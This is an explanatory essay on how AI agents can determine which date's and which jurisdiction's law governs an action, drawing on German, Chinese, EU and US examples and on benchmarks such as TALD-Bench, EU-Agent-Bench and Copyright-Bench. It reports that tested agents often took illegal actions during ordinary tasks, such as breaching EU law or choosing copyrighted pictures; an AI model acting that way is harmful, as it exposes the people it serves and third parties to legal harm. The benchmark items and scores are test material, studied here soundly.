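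An agent can follow a precedent and still warn that it is weak. *Wilko* supported the investors in *Rodriguez de Quijas* when they sued, but the Court applied the new rule to them. An agent advising them should have warned them of that risk. Likewise, the personnel office's agent could decline to process the removal on 28 June, explain that the Supreme Court was about to rule on the question, and leave the officials to decide whether to carry out the removal themselves and defend it in court.

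## Retroactive changes and the date that fixes the governing law

The investors in *Rodriguez de Quijas* lost under a rule that the Supreme Court adopted in their own case. By contrast, the old law still governs an objection that a tenant emailed in December 2024, so the objection remains invalid even though the law has since changed in tenants' favour.

An agent can be wrong about the past for two unrelated reasons. It may apply today's rule to an event that an older rule governs, or it may have applied the right rule at the time, and a court or legislature later changed the legal effect of what it did. Better legal knowledge would prevent only the first error, because in the second case the law had not yet changed when the agent acted.

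### Old events under old law

Most legal systems start from non-retroactivity, the principle that a new rule governs only what happens after it takes effect. People can only plan around rules that exist when they act. A court hearing a case years later therefore normally applies the version of the law in force when the decisive event happened.

In a test question by Prior and colleagues, a German police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech on 3 March 2017. The officer immediately orders a blood sample without consulting the judge on duty, because he believes he can decide such cases himself. At the time, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure reserved the decision for a judge unless waiting would endanger the investigation. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order the sample themselves for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving,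 even when the case isn't urgent. The officer's order was unlawful, although the same order would be lawful today.

If the motorist's trial takes place in October 2017, the court needs the law of more than one date:

| Question | Date of the law that answers it |
|---|---|
| Was the order for the blood sample lawful? | 3 March 2017 |
| What sentence can the motorist receive? | 3 March 2017, unless the law has since become milder |
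| How must the court run the hearing? | The day of the hearing |

An agent that applies the law from one date to the whole file will get something wrong. It would also be wrong to conclude that the court must ignore the sample, because German courts don't automatically exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully.

The date can be unreliable. The question places the traffic stop on a Tuesday, but 3 March 2017 was a Friday. The error doesn't matter here because no plausible correction moves the stop past August. In a real file, a wrong date could put an event on the wrong side of an amendment.

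Often the hard part is deciding which event counts. In another of the German questions, an auditor carelessly approves a company's false accounts on 10 March 2020, and the company later loses 1.2 million euros as a result. At the time of the audit, the law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at one million euros. The cap is now 1.5 million for companies of this kind. The file contains the dates of the audit, the loss and the claim. The date of the audit determines which cap applies, so the company can recover only one million.

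### Rules that pick another date

Lawmakers often depart from this starting point. When China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, its Supreme People's Court issued transitional rules, which Huang and colleagues describe. Under them, the Code applies to earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no provision on the point. A single contract can also fall under both laws. If the parties signed it in 2019 and were still performing it in 2021, the Code governs a dispute about the later performance.

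Criminal law has an exception of its own, the milder-law rule. States generally may not punish people for acts that were legal at the time, or raise the penalty afterwards. But if the legislature lowers the penalty before the judgment, the defendant usually benefits. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, guarantees this, and section 2 of the German Criminal Code requires courts to apply the mildest version. If S(x, t) is the sentence for facts x under the law of date t, the governing date is

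t* = the date between offence and judgment at which S(x, t) is lowest

Suppose the maximum sentence was five years on the day of the offence. If parliament has since cut it to three, the maximum is three years. If parliament has raised it to seven, the maximum stays at five. In the United States, by contrast, a general federal statute preserves the old penalty for offences committed before the change unless Congress provides otherwise.

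A look-up system's date filter keeps only the version of a law in force on one day, so in a German criminal case it could discard the version that governs. The filter would have to keep every version in force at any time between the offence and the judgment, and the model would have to compare their penalties. Germany excludes laws made for a limited period from this comparison, and courts still apply them to acts from that period even after they expire.

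Through reason-based training, a model could learn that non-retroactivity protects people who relied on the old law, and so work out why a change that only helps them may apply retroactively. But it could not infer from this reason that Germany and the United States differ on whether a new, lighter penalty applies to past conduct.

### Fifty-two thousand Chinese judgments

Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench ("temporal applicable-law determination") to measure whether models choose the right version of the law by themselves. It contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the Civil Code and half citing the statutes it replaced. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply.

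The score for a case is

provisions that the model named in the right version / provisions that the model or the court named

If the court relied on two articles of the old Contract Law and the model names one correctly but gives the Civil Code's version of the other, the score is 1/2. If the model also adds an irrelevant article, the score falls to 1/3. The percentages below are averages of these scores, not the share of cases a model got entirely right.

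The team tested nine models four times each, using random samples of 100 cases of each kind per run. Every model scored at least 70% when the Civil Code governed and less than 25% when the older law did. Applying the Civil Code to old cases accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, and the reverse mistake for at most 14%.

Some of the models nevertheless knew the material well. In one test, they read a provision and identified whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. They were right 88% to 100% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In another test, they answered 16 questions that applied the transitional rules to simple conditions, and all of them scored above 80%. The models mostly chose correctly between old and new law when that was the whole task, but they seldom made the choice at all when solving a case.

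The researchers then added one of two hints to the prompt. The short one reminded the model to consider the timing of events and retroactivity. The longer one also summarised the principle of non-retroactivity and its exceptions.

| Model | New law governs, no hint | Old law governs, no hint | Old law, short hint | Old law, longer hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 9% | 39% | 44% |
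| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 8% | 34% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 1% | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 15% | 33% | 32% |
| Qwen3-80B | 80% | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80% | 9% | 28% | 30% |

GPT-5.4 improved from 24% to 42% with the short hint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 14% to 47%. For most models, the short hint produced most of the improvement, and spelling out the rules added little.

The hints also changed which models did best. Without them, models' scores on general reasoning tests barely correlated with their scores on old-law cases (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19). With the short hint, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70. Capable models can apparently work out the governing law once something prompts them to. The team also measured four models' uncertainty at the points where their reasoning discussed versions of the law. It rose with both hints, which is consistent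 with the models no longer assuming that the Civil Code applied, but doesn't prove it.

Huang's team tested the hints only on cases under the old law, so nobody knows how much they lower accuracy on cases under the new law. Results from newer models give some reason for concern. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12% on old-law cases and 79% on new-law cases. With medium reasoning, it scored 41% and 68%. Its new-law score fell as its old-law score rose, which suggests that part of the improvement came from a weaker general preference for new law. No model in the study scored higher than 41% on old-law cases without a hint, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32%.

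The models' preference for new law doesn't fit well with the Indian audit's theory that decades of old judgments lead models to apply the old rule. China's older statutes also had decades of judgments behind them, yet models answering from memory preferred the Civil Code. The Code is probably an unusual case, since it replaced several statutes at once and attracted enormous publicity. After a one-word amendment to a tenancy law, models could well favour the old rule instead.

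The easiest step for a supplier is to put the reminder in the system prompt. The reminder contains no law, so amendments can't make it outdated. A score below 55% is still far too low for an agent that acts on its answers, so the supplier should also have the agent list the dates in a file and state which one it is using for each legal question.

### Recognising a version and naming it

Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. But their test of versions offered two choices and concerned one very well-known reform. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test of 452 questions, in which the model was given the name of a Chinese statute and a date and had to name the version in force on that date. In another 480 questions, the model was given a version and only had to say whether it was in force.

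| Model | Names the version, without reasoning | With reasoning | Judges a given version, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 59% | 67% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 61% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46% | 58% | 61% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 37% | 49% | 79% |

The best model named the right version of the statute only 61% of the time. Reasoning helped models greatly when they judged a version supplied in the question, but it barely helped the two best models name one, probably because reasoning can't recover a label that a model hasn't memorized. GPT-5.4 counted the days between two events in a case correctly 98% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. Many wrong answers gave the right statute but not the right version label. GPT-5.4 usually left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal texts, more often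 invented one.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent needs a reminder to ask which date governs and a dated collection that supplies the text for that date. Huang's team points out that neither replaces the other, because a date filter can't tell whether an exception applies.

### Repeal and annulment

None of this helps when lawmakers change the legal status of an act after the agent has carried it out. The effect on past acts depends on whether they repeal the rule or annul it. A repeal normally ends the rule for the future and doesn't affect what people did under it. An annulment removes the rule and its effects, as though the rule had never been valid.

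In *Changing Legal Systems*, a pair of papers from 2008, Governatori and Rotolo worked out how a program could represent the difference between repeal and annulment. They imagine a 2006 rule under which anyone with an income below 5,000 euros counts as needy, and another that lets needy people live in a council house for free. In 2007 the threshold drops to 3,000 euros, and needy people also become entitled to medical aid. If lawmakers repeal the 2006 income rule, someone who earns 4,000 euros may keep the house but doesn't qualify for medical aid. If they annul it, that person never counted as needy and never had a right to the house. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, where a repeal cancels some past effects but not others.

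Retroactivity doesn't change the past, as Governatori and Rotolo stress. It changes what follows from the past when someone looks back at it under today's law. They therefore use two timelines. One tracks successive versions of the whole legal system, and each version contains its own timeline of which rules applied when. In the notation for legal answers, L(x, t, p) needs a further date s, the day on which someone asks:

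L(x, t, p, s)

| Event | Asked at the time | Asked after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sample ordered in March 2017, law amended in August | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| House granted in 2006, rule repealed in 2007 | Valid | Valid |
| House granted in 2006, rule annulled in 2007 | Valid | Never valid |

Unlike an ordinary amendment, an annulment changes the law for governing dates that have already passed. A complete archive of the statutes of 2006, saved at the end of that year, would be wrong about 2006 from the next year on. A collection of dated law therefore has to record when each entry changed as well as the period it covers.

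Undoing the effects takes more than deleting the rule. Governatori and Rotolo give an abstract example with four rules, which might look like this in practice:

1. A person with an income below 5,000 euros is needy.
2. A needy person on the waiting list gets a council house.
3. A person in a council house pays a reduced water bill.
4. A person over 65 pays a reduced water bill.

If lawmakers annul rule 1, a program that merely deletes it will still record the house as properly granted, because rule 2 remains valid and its conditions were met at the time. The program has to find and cancel everything that depended on the annulled status, unless something else supports it. A 70-year-old tenant loses the house but keeps the reduced bill because of rule 4. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later found that simpler methods can handle some annulments and repeals,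 under certain restrictions.

### Rulings that reach back

Court decisions usually apply to earlier events by default, because a court that interprets a statute states what the statute has meant all along. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that a rule it applies to the parties before it also governs all other cases still open on direct review. Most cases that have ended stay closed. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declares a statute void, final civil judgments based on it stand but can no longer be enforced, and people convicted under it can seek a new trial.

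Berlin's rent cap, a 2020 state law, froze most rents in the city and from November of that year required landlords to lower rents that were far above its limits. In April 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court published a decision declaring the law void from the start, because Berlin had no power to make it. Tenants who had paid what the law required then owed the difference. Vonovia, Germany's largest landlord, waived its claims, while other landlords asked tenants to pay.

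Courts can postpone the consequences of striking down a national act. Agence Europe's *Effects of invalidated national act can be temporarily kept in place* reports a ruling by the EU's highest court that lets national courts temporarily keep the effects of an unlawful national act. One condition is that striking it down at once would leave a harmful gap in the law that implements an EU directive. The effects may last only as long as the authorities need to fix the problem.

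### The end of the Privacy Shield

On 16 July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the European Commission's 2016 Privacy Shield decision and granted no such delay. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally allows companies to send personal data abroad only if the data will have adequate protection there. The Commission can certify that a country provides this protection, and the Privacy Shield decision certified it for American companies that joined the scheme. More than 5,000 of them relied on the decision, according to the ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement* (2020).

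Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had complained that American law did not protect his data from the US authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), announced that the Privacy Shield was invalid but that standard contractual clauses, model contract terms that many companies used instead, remained valid.

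A week later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the judgment of the Court of Justice* (2020) that transfers under the Privacy Shield were now illegal. There was no grace period, because the Court had struck down the scheme "without maintaining its effects". But when the Court invalidated an earlier scheme, Safe Harbour, in October 2015, regulators had given companies until the following January before enforcing the ruling, according to Hogan Lovells' *Key take aways for international data transfers from the EDPB guidance*.

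The EDPB explained that companies using standard clauses also had to assess whether American law undermined those clauses, and had to do the same for any other country outside the EU. A company that found the protection inadequate, even with extra safeguards, had to suspend or end the transfers. If it meant to continue anyway, it had to notify its regulator. Letting someone abroad access data in Europe, for instance to maintain a server, also counted as a transfer.

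Using an AI agent can itself transfer personal data abroad. If the landlord's agent runs on a model hosted in the United States, every tenant email it reads is sent there. An agent that relied only on the 2020 ruling striking down the Privacy Shield would now be out of date too, because the Commission adopted a replacement in July 2023.

### Why no agent could have complied in advance

If the landlord's agent had been at work on 15 July 2020, it might have had to decide whether to send a file to a US company under the Privacy Shield. The Court could uphold the scheme or strike it down the next day. The agent had no way to find out which that evening, so it would have had to make the same choice in either case. Sending the file would have meant relying on an invalid decision if the Court struck the scheme down, while refusing would have meant turning down a lawful instruction if the Court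 upheld it.

The argument applies however the agent stores the law, because constraints, training and look-up can only use information that exists when the agent acts. Legislation can create the same problem. Germany backdated a rule on the digital pension overview, and nobody could have looked it up in the ten months before it was published.

Forecasting can help an agent limit the damage. By July 2020 the Court had struck down Safe Harbour, and one of its advisers had expressed doubts about the Privacy Shield. A cautious agent might have recommended signing standard clauses as a fallback or keeping the most sensitive files in Europe. But it would have had no basis for treating the Privacy Shield as invalid, just as a trial judge had no basis for ignoring *Humphrey's* before June 2026.

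Under a fair definition, a law-following agent therefore has to be judged by the law as it stood when it acted, with added duties for what it does after a retroactive change. The problem is smallest in criminal law, where the ban on retroactive punishment protects people who followed the law at the time. O'Keefe and his co-authors gave priority to criminal law, but the problem is much larger in tax, data protection and tenancy law.

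### Stopping, undoing and telling people

The three approaches leave a company with different tools once the ruling arrives.

| Task | Written constraints | Reason-based training | Law look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Someone switches off the rule | The model keeps its old knowledge until retraining | The agent stops at its next search, if the collection notes the ruling |
| Undo | A program reruns the stored cases | The model can judge which reversals would be unfair | Stored texts show which acts relied on the void rule |
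| Notify | The program lists the people affected | The model can explain the change to each of them | The agent can find out whom the law requires it to tell |
| Keep a record | Rule, version and author | Nothing in the weights shows which text the model relied on | Text, source and date, if the developer saves them |

Some acts are hard to stop because they repeat without a new decision. A company may have checked the law in 2018, set up a nightly backup to an American server and never considered the question again. Checking the law at the moment of acting doesn't help if no agent is deciding anything at that moment. Each standing arrangement therefore needs its own entry naming the legal act it depends on, so that a program can find every backup that relies on the Privacy Shield within minutes of the ruling.

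In July 2020, too, deleting one line from a rule file would not have been enough. The line on standard clauses would have remained, without the assessment that the EDPB now required. A model that took into account the Court's reasons for objecting to American surveillance law would have been more likely to infer that the objection also applied to the clauses. Reasons are useful here because the Court has published them and they explain an existing rule.

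When a ruling changes the law retroactively, a person should usually decide whether an AI agent reverses its past actions. The landlord's agent could calculate every tenant's arrears the morning after the Berlin decision if it had kept a record of the old rents. But in Germany, arrears of two months' rent can justify ending a tenancy, and a program that sends termination notices at that threshold might have sent them to tenants who had obeyed the law. It was up to the landlord whether to claim the money, allow instalments or waive it, as Vonovia did. An agent that reverses its own past actions can also cause unnecessary harm, because final judgments and completed transactions often remain valid after such a ruling.

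Giving notice is more urgent. The agent should tell its principal which actions relied on the void rule, which of those are still under way, and whether there is a deadline for contacting a regulator. Under the EDPB's guidance, the company that sent the data had to give notice, so an agent should prepare the notice and let the company send it. Tenants also need to hear early, preferably before the first demand for arrears.

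All of this depends on what the agent saved when it acted. For each decision with legal consequences, the record should contain the facts it used, the governing date it chose, the text and version of the rule, and the day it consulted the rule. It should also link each act to the earlier ones it relied on, because otherwise nobody can trace the effects of an annulled rule in the way that Governatori and Rotolo describe. A record of the outcome alone would show that a tenant paid 600 euros in December 2020, but not that the agent had lowered the rent because of the cap. Such records contain personal data, so the company can't keep them indefinitely. It would be sensible to keep them for as long as someone could still bring a claim, though that period can also change.

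## Deciding which jurisdiction's law applies

Berlin's rent cap covered a flat in Berlin even if the landlord lived in Madrid, because rules of that kind depend on where the building is. Most of an AI agent's actions aren't tied to one place in this way. An agent can email a person in one country from a server in a second, on behalf of a user in a third, and all three countries may have rules about that email.

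### Why place is harder than date

Most legal questions have one governing date, and only one version of each statute was in force on that date. Determining the jurisdiction is harder because several laws can apply to the same act. Connecting facts, which link a case to a territory, can also point to different jurisdictions. They include a person's home, the site of an accident and the location of a server.

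Deciding which law applies is relatively easy for a self-driving car. Traffic law depends on where the car is driving, not where its owner or manufacturer is based, and satellite positioning can locate the car. For example, most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, but New York City allows the turn only where a sign permits it. A table of rules by location is enough to determine which rule applies at a given junction. German law also requires an authority to approve the area in which a driverless vehicle operates, so it is clear before the first trip whose rules apply.

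An agent that works by email or phone has no single location, so in the notation L(x, t, p), p may have several values or none that anyone can observe.

### How courts choose

Choice of law refers to the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a matter with links to several. These rules vary with the kind of law involved.

| Kind of question | Usual test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The law the parties chose; without a choice, a rule for that type of contract | In the EU, a lease normally falls under the law of the country where the flat is |
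| Harm to someone | In the EU, usually the country where the damage occurs; in many US states, the state with the most significant relationship to the case | A defective heater shipped from Italy burns a tenant in Munich, and German law normally governs |
| Crime | No choice: each state applies its own criminal law to the acts it covers | Two countries can prosecute the same fraud |
| Regulation | Each regulator asks whether its own statute covers the business | The GDPR covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU |

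The first two rows select one law for each issue, while the last two let laws pile up. If P(x) is the set of jurisdictions whose criminal or regulatory law covers the act x, the act is lawful only if

L(x, t, p) = "lawful" for every p in P(x)

An agent that looks for "the" applicable law will therefore stop too early whenever a crime or a regulation is at stake.

Even for contracts and injuries, small facts can change which law applies. Under EU rules, the law of the landlord's country governs a lease of up to six months for private use if the tenant is a private person who also lives in that country. So if two residents of Vienna agree on a four-month lease in Munich without choosing a law, Austrian law applies. If the lease were for seven months, German law would apply.

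Courts also apply the choice-of-law rules of their own country or state, so the governing law can depend on where somebody later sues. For some wrongs, including violations of privacy, it can depend on the victim's choice. A German court normally applies the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted, but the victim may demand the law of the place where the harm occurred. An agent cannot look up that choice when it acts, because the victim makes it months later.

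### Where an AI agent is

Kolt and colleagues start from what they call established principles of conflict of laws, or choice of law. They also suggest that an AI system could follow the legal rules that would apply if it were a human actor. That works well for the content of a rule, since the same conduct is fraud whoever commits it. It works less well for deciding which jurisdiction's rules apply, because a human actor has a physical location. Anyone applying the suggestion to a phone call has to choose a location for the hypothetical human.

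The candidates that Kolt and colleagues list give very different answers. The server's location is the weakest. A cloud provider may send one request to Virginia and the next to Ireland depending on load, and the law that applies to a tenant's letter should not change between paragraphs for that reason. Using the developer's home would apply California law to everyone who uses a Californian model. The user's home is a better guide to what the user may do, but it ignores the person the user is dealing with.

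When a rule exists to protect a person, the strongest case is for applying the law of the place where that person is. The democratic argument for law-following AI supports the same choice, because a tenant in Munich could vote for the parliament that wrote Germany's privacy rules but had no say in New York's. However, an agent that publishes a web page affects people in every country at once, and if it obeyed all of their laws, it could publish very little.

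Users, developers, courts or legislators could decide which law applies, but each has a weakness. Users would tend to pick the most lenient law. Developers would pick one they know, or one that limits their liability. Courts have the authority to decide, but they do so only after the event. Legislators can settle the matter in advance, as the EU did for contracts and injuries, but each legislature can make rules only for its own territory unless it makes a treaty.

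Kolt and colleagues identify three sources an AI agent can use to work out which jurisdiction's law applies: geolocation data, information the system has about the user or deployer, and legal agreements that name a jurisdiction. Agreements are the clearest of the three but also the easiest to overrate. A landlord and a software supplier can agree that Delaware law governs their contract, but that clause does not bind a tenant who never signed it, and it cannot override any jurisdiction's criminal law.

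### What developers tell their models

Both leading American developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and both leave most of this to judgement.

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks its rules by authority. Root-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, include prohibitions on behaviour that could violate laws. Guidelines, the lowest level, can be overridden by implicit cues in the context. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, adapting a model to a country may change only guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance", so higher-level rules can change only to comply with local law. OpenAI also promised to be open about significant adaptations to local law, especially where they could affect fundamental human rights.

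In February 2026, OpenAI added principles for localizing ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* presents the Model Spec's rules as applying everywhere the company deploys its models, with red lines on safety and human rights that also bind its projects with governments. This system of written constraints, with a fixed core and local exceptions, suits cases where a government passes a law about chatbots and OpenAI's lawyers have time to respond. It is much less useful to an agent that has to decide within a second whether it may record a call.

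The current version of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the order of authority is essentially unchanged, but the stated purpose of root-level rules now gives more weight to "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz dislikes the shift because it came at the expense of preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command. Because the rule refers to "applicable" laws, a model has to work out which jurisdiction's law applies before it can obey the rule. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives as a reason for relying on models here that they should be able to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

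Two examples in the 2025 Spec show that such a document is far from a legal test. One user asks for an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that excludes white people, and the model should leave out the exclusion. Another asks for one that excludes parents, and the model should write it as requested. The Spec classifies both requests under hateful content and abuse, but their legality is a separate question because American housing law also protects families with children. A federal appeals court on the West Coast held in 2012 that this law does not cover the choice of a flatmate, but Brooklyn is in a different circuit, so the ruling is not binding there.

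Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which belongs to no single country, and some from Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer draws on such texts. The January 2026 revision lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, and it prohibits Claude from helping businesses take clearly illegal actions against their users. The "clearly illegal" standard is workable for theft but gives little help with an act that is legal in New York and a crime in Munich. The person who needs protection is also often not the user.

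### Tests under one legal system

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents break EU law during ordinary work. The team wrote 60 harmless requests and expanded them to 600, spread evenly over data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. In each one, the agent works for an organisation in the EU and can complete the task legally or illegally. A program compared the agent's tool calls with a list of illegal choices, each with a citation to the legislation. The team ran every request ten times on each model.

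| Model | Runs without an illegal action |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Kimi K2 | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38% |

The ranking is unreliable because the margins of error are around nine points either way. Scores were low enough overall to matter, although all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The team also discarded every run in which the model did not call the necessary tool, so a model that stopped to ask about the law got no credit. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs were kept.

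The researchers then put the text of the relevant articles into Gemini 2.5 Flash's system prompt and told it to comply, which made a negligible difference. This is evidence against relying on law look-up, since the model had the text a perfect search would have returned. But the right text helped a great deal in the German test. The most likely explanation is that the German questions asked about the law, while the EU requests asked for a piece of work, and the model did not connect the articles with the settings it was choosing. The experiment tested only one model and had wide margins of error, so it could also have missed an improvement of several points.

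*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found a similar weakness under American law. Eleven models chose pictures for websites, T-shirts and slide decks from a pool of 200 images, half of them free to use. The models had to read the label in each file's data to find out whether a picture was free. They often picked protected pictures when equally good free ones were available. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced the violations, but models that received it still broke the rule considerably more often than people who received it.

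The benchmark covers only the United States. This matters for its free pictures, which come from the National Park Service and are labeled public domain because US law gives works of the federal government no copyright. That rule does not stop the US government from claiming copyright abroad, so an agent building a website for a shop in Munich could read the label correctly and still lack a sound legal basis for using the picture.

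### The Canadian and Quebec agent

Quebec is a good place to test an agent's choice of law because businesses there are subject to several lawmakers at once. The provincial privacy statute generally applies to a corner shop and the federal one to a bank. Federal law can also apply when personal data cross the provincial border.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) presents an agent for this setting. Its collection holds thirteen documents: three federal, four from Quebec, three from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, scores each text from 0 to 1 for compliance. A score of 0.8 or lower triggers a rewrite, followed by human review if the rewrite fails. In a September 2026 test, the agent sorted all fifteen sample texts correctly, with compliant texts scoring at least 0.90 and the others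 at most 0.05.

The result shows that the software runs, but very little about how well it handles law. Ten of the fifteen texts describe obvious violations, such as an embargo on essential medicines against an invented country. A capable model would recognise these without being given any statute, as the two researchers acknowledge. They did not test the system without the legal collection for comparison. Fifteen right answers out of fifteen are also compatible with a true accuracy of 80%.

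The agent is also limited by how it uses the collection. When it starts, it retrieves the three of the collection's 847 passages that are closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarises them. It then uses that summary for every text, whether the text concerns privacy or trade sanctions, instead of searching for the relevant law. It therefore never has to choose between the federal and the Quebec statute.

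Whoever sets up the system can switch it to another jurisdiction by pointing it at a different folder of laws and set of prompts, without changing the code. But they make this choice before the first case arrives, and it applies to every case, including any that falls under another province's law.

### Which country a model assumes

An agent that answers a legal question without knowing which jurisdiction's law applies has in effect assumed one. Much of the legal text available in English is American, so a model could well lean towards American law when a question in English doesn't name a place.

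None of these three tests can detect such a lean, because each stays within one legal system. The poor scores on EU-Agent-Bench are equally consistent with a model that follows American habits in a European office and one that doesn't take law into account at all. Moving the same 60 requests to an office in Texas would help distinguish these explanations. If an agent makes the same tool calls in both places, even where the laws differ, it is ignoring the location.

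Research on dates gives some reason to suspect that models default to one jurisdiction's law. The models Huang and colleagues tested mostly applied China's new Code to old cases, and a hint about timing helped. Reminding models to check which jurisdiction's law applies might also help.

Language is a poor guide to location. The Canadian team wrote its prompts in French because the local documents are in French. A model that assumed French text came from France would apply the wrong country's law to every French text from Trois-Rivières. The same error could occur with German texts from Austria or Switzerland.

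### Recording a phone call

Suppose the owner of the Munich flat lives in New York. The tenant has objected to the termination by email, and the landlord tells the agent to phone the tenant, discuss the hardship and record the call for the file. The rules on secret recording differ between the places involved:

| Connecting fact | Place | Is the landlord's own consent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| User | New York | Yes |
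| Server | Virginia | Yes |
| Developer of the model | California | No, everyone in a confidential call must consent |
| Company that runs the agent | Berlin | No, secret recording is a crime |
| Person called | Munich | No, secret recording is a crime |

An agent that follows the law where the user or the server is located records without asking, while an agent that follows any of the other three asks first. In Germany, recording without permission is punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison.

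German criminal law covers acts committed in Germany and acts whose result occurs there. Lawyers could argue about where the result of a recording occurs, but the tenant spoke in Munich, so a careful agent should not rely on the argument that it occurred elsewhere. If the tenant sues for damages in Germany, they can ask the court to apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. German law also governs the lease, but that hardly matters because leases rarely mention phone calls.

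The California Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Brokers in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, which Georgia's law allowed and California's did not. The court compared how much each state's policy would suffer if its law were not applied, and concluded that California's would suffer more. It allowed the clients to seek an order against future secret recording, but refused them damages for past recordings because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's law. The court pointed out that a company can usually avoid the dispute by announcing at the start of a call that it is recording.

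#### A table of rules by place

Written constraints work well here once somebody has made a table of each place's rules. A row for each of about 190 countries and 50 American states makes some 240 rows, and more if the Australian states, whose rules also differ, are listed separately. A table of every pair of places would need 28,920 entries. The supplier can avoid that by having the program look up the row for each person on the call and apply the stricter rule. If each row changed as often as the Thai civil code, about three would change each year, which one lawyer can follow.

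The rule for picking rows needs more care than the rows themselves. A supplier that started in the American market may have written "use the state of the account holder" and left that line unchanged as it added countries. The program would then use the New York row for the call to Munich and record the call, even though the German row was correct.

Applying the stricter rule works for this call because no law involved requires the landlord to record in secret. It fails when two jurisdictions impose incompatible requirements. It also rules out lawful recordings when both people are in a place with a lenient rule. For example, a tenant in New York may lawfully record a landlord's phone threats as evidence, but an agent that applied the German rule worldwide would refuse to help.

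#### Reasons that cross the border

Consent rules exist for much the same reason everywhere. People speak differently when they are being recorded, so they should know about it. A model that has learned this reason will ask the tenant before recording even if it knows no German law, which is the correct behaviour in this example. This is one of the best cases so far for reason-based training.

However, the reason does not show whether a tenant who hears the announcement and stays on the line has consented, or whether the landlord may give the recording to a court. New York's rule also has a reason, since it lets people protect themselves against someone who later denies what was said. A model cannot work out from these two reasons which one a given legislature preferred.

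#### A look-up with the wrong address

Law look-up could find the German provision, its penalty and the commentary on consent without anyone having made a table, but the agent must first choose a jurisdiction to search. If it wrongly takes "New York" from the landlord's profile, it will retrieve the right New York statute in the right version and cite it correctly. A lawyer who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, and a date filter can't help because the text is current.

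Each of the signals that Kolt and colleagues mention can be wrong. An internet address may belong to a company network in another country, a profile may be years old, and a phone number shows only where someone got it. A German mobile number works in Lisbon, and Americans routinely keep their area code when they move to another state. Suppose the number is misleading for one person in twenty, and a quarter of those people are in a place with stricter recording rules than the place their number comes from. An agent that makes 400 calls a day and relies on the number would make five unlawful recordings a day, however good its legal database is.

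When the location is unknown, the agent can sometimes choose an action that is legal in every place that might apply, such as asking for consent. Other tasks have no such option. In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user wants "is weed legal here?" translated into German. A model can translate the question without knowing the location, but it would need to know where "here" is to answer it. If it doesn't know, it should ask or say that the answer depends on the place.

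Asking the user can also mislead the agent, because a user who wants permission has a motive to name a lenient place. The agent should therefore give the most weight to what the person protected by the rule says. The tenant has little reason to lie about being in Munich, and if the agent asks for consent at the start of the call, it does not need to know where the tenant is.

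## When two jurisdictions demand incompatible things

An agent that asks the Munich tenant for permission before recording the call obeys the law of all five places linked to the call. The laws differ, but the conflict is only apparent because at least one action complies with all of them. In a true conflict, every available action breaks at least one applicable law.

Let A_p be the set of actions that jurisdiction p permits in a given situation, and let P be the set of jurisdictions whose law applies. The agent may choose from the overlap:

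A = ⋂ A_p, taken over every p in P

New York permits the landlord's agent to record secretly, to record with permission or not to record at all. Germany permits only the last two, so either of those complies with both laws. A true conflict arises when no option is legal in both jurisdictions.

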